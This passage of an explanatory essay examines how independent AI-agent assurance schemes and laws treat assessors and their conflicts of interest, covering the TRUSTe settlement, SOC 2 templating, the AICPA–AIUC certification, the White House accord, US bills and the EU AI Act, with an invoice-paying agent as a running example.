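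In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual review of certified sites more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled. The seals stayed on display, so visitors couldn't tell that a review had been missed. Anyone relying on a 12-month agent certificate with quarterly tests therefore has reason to look for the date and result of each test.

No comparable study of AIUC-1 exists yet. Such a study would need a random sample of certified and uncertified agents that do similar work, and a laboratory with no stake in the outcome to run the same attacks on both groups. If certified invoice agents paid forged invoices about as often as uncertified ones, relying parties could ignore the certificate.

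### Templated audits and the AICPA's new offering

SOC 2 shows that professional oversight doesn't remove these pressures. Zeltser writes that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. In 2026, reports that audits had been written from templates added to the concern. Some shared wording is harmless, because many suppliers use the same controls. But an auditor may also describe tests it didn't carry out for that client, and someone reading a single report can't detect this.

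Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board responded to the risk with guidance on finding risks in SOC 2 work. In peer review, one accounting firm checks a sample of another's audits. According to CertPro, a compliance company, the AICPA told firms to adapt their tests to each client and planned to increase its oversight of these reviews from June 1, 2026. The guidance doesn't establish how many templated reports were false. It also leaves in place the familiar weakness that a firm normally chooses its own peer reviewer.

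In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC partnered on an AI assurance certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of two existing schemes, SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

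Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense for the invoice agent. SOC 2 could cover the server that holds the signing key and the employees who can change the gateway's settings, while AIUC-1 covers planted instructions and misuse of the payment tool. A buyer that now requests both reports would have less to coordinate. The accounting firm would also have to follow professional independence rules, backed by peer review.

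Joining the schemes doesn't by itself separate AIUC's roles. Someone still has to decide how hard the attacks on the agent should be, and the accounting profession's rules were written for accountants. The AICPA now has an interest in the success of a product that carries its name. Relying parties should ask whether the combined report includes the agent's test results, and who has the authority to refuse a certificate if AIUC and the accounting firm disagree.

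### The White House accord

Governments have so far focused more on the companies that develop models than on individual agents. The White House accord of September 29, 2026 gives AI developers until December 31 to hire external auditors. The head of Schellman objected that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor. Schellman sells such audits and would probably benefit from a definition that favours established firms, but the objection is sound. Without a definition, a developer could meet the deadline by hiring a firm with no experience of testing models, or one that gets most of its income from the developer.

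The accord covers developers' safeguards. An audit under it might examine how the developer of the invoice agent's model tests new versions and protects its weights, but it wouldn't examine the vendor's harness, the company's payment limits or the gateway. The vendor could truthfully advertise its agent as running on "an audited model", but the audit would cover only that component.

*Assessing AI* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights organisation, argues that the purpose of an assessment should determine how broad its questions are and how independent the assessor needs to be. By that standard, the invoice agent's vendor can use its own staff to look for faults before a release, since it wants to find them. When the vendor wants to persuade a bank that the agent is safe, it needs an assessor that loses nothing by reporting bad news. The assessor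 also needs enough access to check the claim, and the bank needs to see the assessment's methods and limits as well as its conclusion.

### Assessment laws and proposals

American proposals differ mainly in how they would treat assessors. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to disclose how much they used third-party evaluators. This lets the public see who was involved, but a developer that used no evaluators can comply by saying so.

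The VET AI Act, a bill first introduced in the US Senate in 2024, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for internal and external assessments of AI. An advisory committee would recommend qualifications for the assessors, which the accord lacks, according to Schellman's head. But because the guidelines would be voluntary, a developer could still choose an unqualified firm.

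SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, went further by proposing that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and that certification give a developer a defence in some lawsuits over harm. The defence would encourage developers to apply, but it would also give them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and people harmed by their systems might lose part of the protection that liability provides. Given the experience in Gujarat, it would be safer for the state to assign each developer a certifier and have someone else repeat a sample of the certifier's tests.

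The European Union's AI Act will let providers of most high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessments, while some biometric systems will need an outside examiner, called a notified body. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice (2025) calls for developers to bring in independent external evaluators. The exceptions include cases when a developer cannot find a qualified one, so much depends on who counts as qualified, as it does under the White House accord.

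The AI Act is stricter about notified bodies, which must be independent of the provider whose system they assess and may not do consultancy work that could conflict with their judgement. A private scheme could adopt the same restriction for agents outside the Act, such as the invoice agent. The body that helped the vendor repair its payment controls would then be barred from testing or certifying the agent, and another body would have to do it.
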